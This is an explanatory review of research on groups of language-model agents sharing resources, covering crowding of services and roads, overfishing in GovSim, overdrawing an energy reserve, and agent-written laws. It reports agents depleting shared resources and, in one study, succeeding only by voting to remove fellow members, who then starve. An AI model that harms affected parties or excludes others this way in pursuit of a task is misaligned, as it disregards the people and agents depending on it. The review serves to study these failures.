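In a public goods game, a selfish agent harms its group by keeping what it could have contributed. When agents share a limited resource, such as a fish stock or a computing service, they can do similar harm by taking too much. Each agent gains from its own overuse while the whole group shares the harm, as when the reinforcement learning agents described earlier stripped their map of apples. A group can also do badly through crowding, which happens when similar agents make the same choice at the same time. If fifty drivers take one road while another is empty, any of them would save time by switching, so selfishness doesn't explain the crowding.

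Reasoning could do more to prevent overuse than crowding. An agent that looks ahead may see that overuse will hurt it later. But crowding ends only if agents do different things, and copies of one model that reason from the same information may all make the same choice.

### How often separate choices overload a service

Suppose seven agents share a service that can handle C requests a round, and each seeks access with probability C/7. Average demand then equals capacity, but actual demand varies. If the agents choose independently, the chance that exactly k of them seek access is

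[7! / (k! (7 − k)!)] × (C/7)^k × (1 − C/7)^(7 − k)

Summing this over every k above C gives the chance of an overload. The table compares independent agents with seven that seek access equally often but all make the same choice in each round. The excess is the average number of requests above capacity, counting rounds without an overload as zero.

| Capacity | Overloads, independent | Overloads, identical | Excess, independent | Excess, identical |
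|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 14% | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 32% | 29% | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 35% | 43% | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 36% | 57% | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 34% | 86% | 0.34 | 0.86 |

Identical choices overload the service less often when capacity is below 3 and more often when it is 3 or higher. Whenever they overload it, all seven agents arrive at once, so the average excess is larger at every capacity. Average demand equals capacity, so the average number of unused places equals the average excess.

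Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that if the choices of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of demand grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With seven agents, a correlation of only 0.2 more than doubles the variance.

### What Johnson's five levels add

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that competed for a resource with a capacity of 1 to 6. They used small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model read the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicted the next one. The experimenter's code turned this prediction into L, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then sought access with probability

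p × L + (1 − p) × (1 − L)

Here p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. Agents at level 1 are identical and fixed. Level 2 lets each agent adapt its p, while level 3 instead gives agents different models. Level 4 has both, and level 5 also lets agents form groups with others of similar disposition. Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically, and ran levels 3 to 5 for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at each capacity.

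When capacity was below about half the population, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it was above about 60 percent, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads. The overload curves for all five levels crossed near one half. Grouping reduced overloads when the resource was scarce but increased them when it was plentiful. In a test with 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

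The title is misleading if "intelligence" means reasoning, because no agent deliberates at any level. The added features are model diversity, adaptation and grouping. Level 1 also has an advantage over the other levels: Johnson built its agents to seek access with probability C/N, so only at that level does the design ensure that average demand matches capacity.

A simpler calculation can largely account for the crossover at levels 4 and 5. The agents' starting values of p are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and so average one half. If the models make similar forecasts, the agents that follow the forecasts balance those that oppose them, and average demand is about 3.5 whatever the capacity. Seven agents tossing fair coins would exceed a capacity of 1 in 94 percent of rounds, a capacity of 3 in 50 percent, a capacity of 4 in 23 percent and a capacity of 6 in less than 1 percent. The coin-tossing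 agents do worse than the independent agents in the table above up to a capacity of 3, and better from 4 onwards.

This calculation ignores adaptation and differences between the forecasts, but it comes close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson reports for level 5 at a capacity of 1. It also suggests that some of the resource goes to waste at high capacity, where overloads are nearly absent. Johnson notes that demand at level 5 stayed around 3 or 4 even when capacity was higher, which leaves two or three places unused at a capacity of 6.

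Overloads are also a poor measure of collective welfare in this game, because an overload can raise the sum of payoffs. An agent scores +1 if it seeks access and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. At a capacity of 1, the group's total is −5 when one agent seeks access and +3 when two do.

The same rule explains why some agents seemed to do well while the system failed. At level 5 and a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts won in 84.2 percent of rounds. But seeking access could succeed only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload, so at least about nine in ten of these wins came from staying away from the resource.

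### Whether larger models crowd more

Johnson cites the study with Mori as evidence that larger commercial models do worse in the same game. With four agents and a capacity of 2, groups of larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8 percent. Four agents that each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31.25 percent.

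Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison between large and small models may be confounded, because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to agents and in how the researchers added randomness. When three larger models shared a system with a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent. This 64-percentage-point difference between personalities is more than three times the gap between the large and small models.

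The optimists' choices were also almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each seek access 80 percent of the time would overload the system in 90 percent of rounds. The optimists may have asked too often simply because their prompt told them to expect an uncrowded bar, not because their reasoning was synchronised.

### A warning that sent everyone down the same road

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a much clearer case of crowding. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. When n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80 × n/N minutes, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly.

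Without any public report, the agents avoided the road that had just been slow, and nearly all of them changed roads every round. Trips averaged 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the previously less crowded road cut the average to 64 minutes. When one more sentence in the tip warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch, about 96 percent of agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

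An agent on the crowded road could have saved a lot of time by switching. If 47 drivers take one road and 3 take the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes but could switch and arrive in 26.4 if no one else switched. Most agents wrote that they expected the others to switch or crowd a road. They all tried to outguess each other in the same way, so the switch they predicted never happened.

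The researchers also tested the same model at different levels of reasoning. With the warning in place, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 at low effort and 74.7 at medium effort. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna. Its groups did not lock onto one road without reasoning, but they did in all ten runs at the default medium effort. The tip alone was enough to cause this, and the average trip took 92.4 minutes.

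Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their habits roughly balanced. In groups of the same size, 98 of 100 GPT agents almost always avoided the tip.

Mixing people with agents raised welfare, but not for everyone equally. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with 96 in all-agent groups. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If these agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have been worse off than the other drivers.

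Giving agents different information also shortened trips. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all received only the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning. When five received the warning and the other 15 received the travel times, the average fell to 65 minutes.

### When more capacity goes unused

In a later study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied how agents respond to correct evidence that a resource has grown. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two computer services before a deadline. Service A was down at first, then recovered and could take six jobs a round. Service B could always take two. The official status report lagged behind and still listed A as unavailable after it recovered.

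The most informative test started just before the deadline, with nine jobs left. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to service A. Services A and B could complete eight jobs between them, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. If all nine chose A, B would go unused and only six jobs could finish.

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all valid requests to A and completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average, about 75 percent of what was possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller service and completed 4.88 jobs, or 61 percent. Sol and Opus crowded A even though both used medium reasoning effort.

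The groups lost work because their choices were too predictable. Self-interest doesn't explain the loss here either. If the other eight agents choose A, a selfish ninth would choose B, where it is certain to succeed, over A, where its chance is two-thirds. In the equilibrium where all nine selfish agents choose A with the same probability, each does so 81 percent of the time, and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. The best average that independent agents with a common probability can reach is only slightly higher, at 7.40.

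Telling the agents that nine jobs remained did not stop the crowding. Haiku still chose A every time, while Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another. The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
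|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, Sol and Gemini each chose A about as often when agents in a group had the same number as when they had different numbers. The gain from different numbers came from agents within a group making different choices. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. A group whose agents all had the same number could therefore move to B together, which completed even fewer jobs than when everyone chose A.

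Explicit rules also helped some models. When agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and all others had to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A looser rule assigned agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose freely. It raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of Luna's free agents also chose B.

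Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. Sending every request to A lost nothing when only six jobs remained or when agents had a second round before the deadline. Evidence that A worked could also be valuable despite the crowding. Sol's groups completed only 2.12 jobs without that evidence.

### Fishing until the lake is empty

Overuse does more harm when a resource is renewable, because what agents take now also reduces later supply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

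Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year. If four agents do so and the fifth takes the remaining 60 tons in the first month, the fifth gets only half of what it would have got over the year by holding back. A selfish agent that looks ahead therefore has good reason to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

Weaker models usually exhausted the resource. Across the fishing game and two similar ones, 8 of the 13 models in the main results never made the resource last the full year, and several always ran out after the first month, leaving each agent with about 20 units. GPT-4o did best, making the resource last the year in 53.3 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 percent. These models are now old, but the results show that more capable models can overuse a shared resource less.

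Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of each catch. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. However, the prompt quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also states the largest catch that the stock can sustain. Being given this figure, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, may have helped the agents as much as thinking about one another did.

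Cooperation was fragile even in the best groups. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent.

### Protecting today's supply at tomorrow's expense

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 shared a renewable energy reserve. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going. It could store energy, cut its demand, contribute to the reserve or draw from it, but could not communicate with the others or see what they contributed or withdrew.

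All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum renewal rate. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve. At 20 percent, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal rate. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest, so the agents were reducing their own future supply.

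The researchers calculated that users who cared only about their own service, but valued the next round at 95 percent of the present one, would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved more like users who gave the future much less weight, so their overuse is better described as short-sighted than as the unavoidable result of self-interest.

### Writing rules when there is not enough for everyone

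Agents can also try to limit overuse by making their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move resources between agents or remove a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

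Rehm tested eight models in five runs each. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 that the agents needed, self-government raised the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for exactly four agents, and the success rate was 0 percent without laws and 2.5 percent with them.

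The agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved the removal. Across all versions of the game, only 1.6 percent of proposals that visibly removed a named member passed. In a separate test, Rehm presented the same removal law in two ways. It received 8 percent approval when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later round.

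Extended reasoning raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs. All 11 successes involved removing members, which Rehm's measure allows because it counts only starvation as a failure. Extended reasoning also reduced overfishing, but the group did not use the fishery more efficiently (42.8 percent, compared with 45.3 percent without it).

A shared treasury of 100 units produced the same success rate in a different way. Feeding the fifth agent takes 7 units a round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for all 12 rounds if the agents passed a law to distribute it. All five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Across all runs, an average of 1.40 agents survived with the treasury, 0.82 with extended reasoning and 0.45 with neither.
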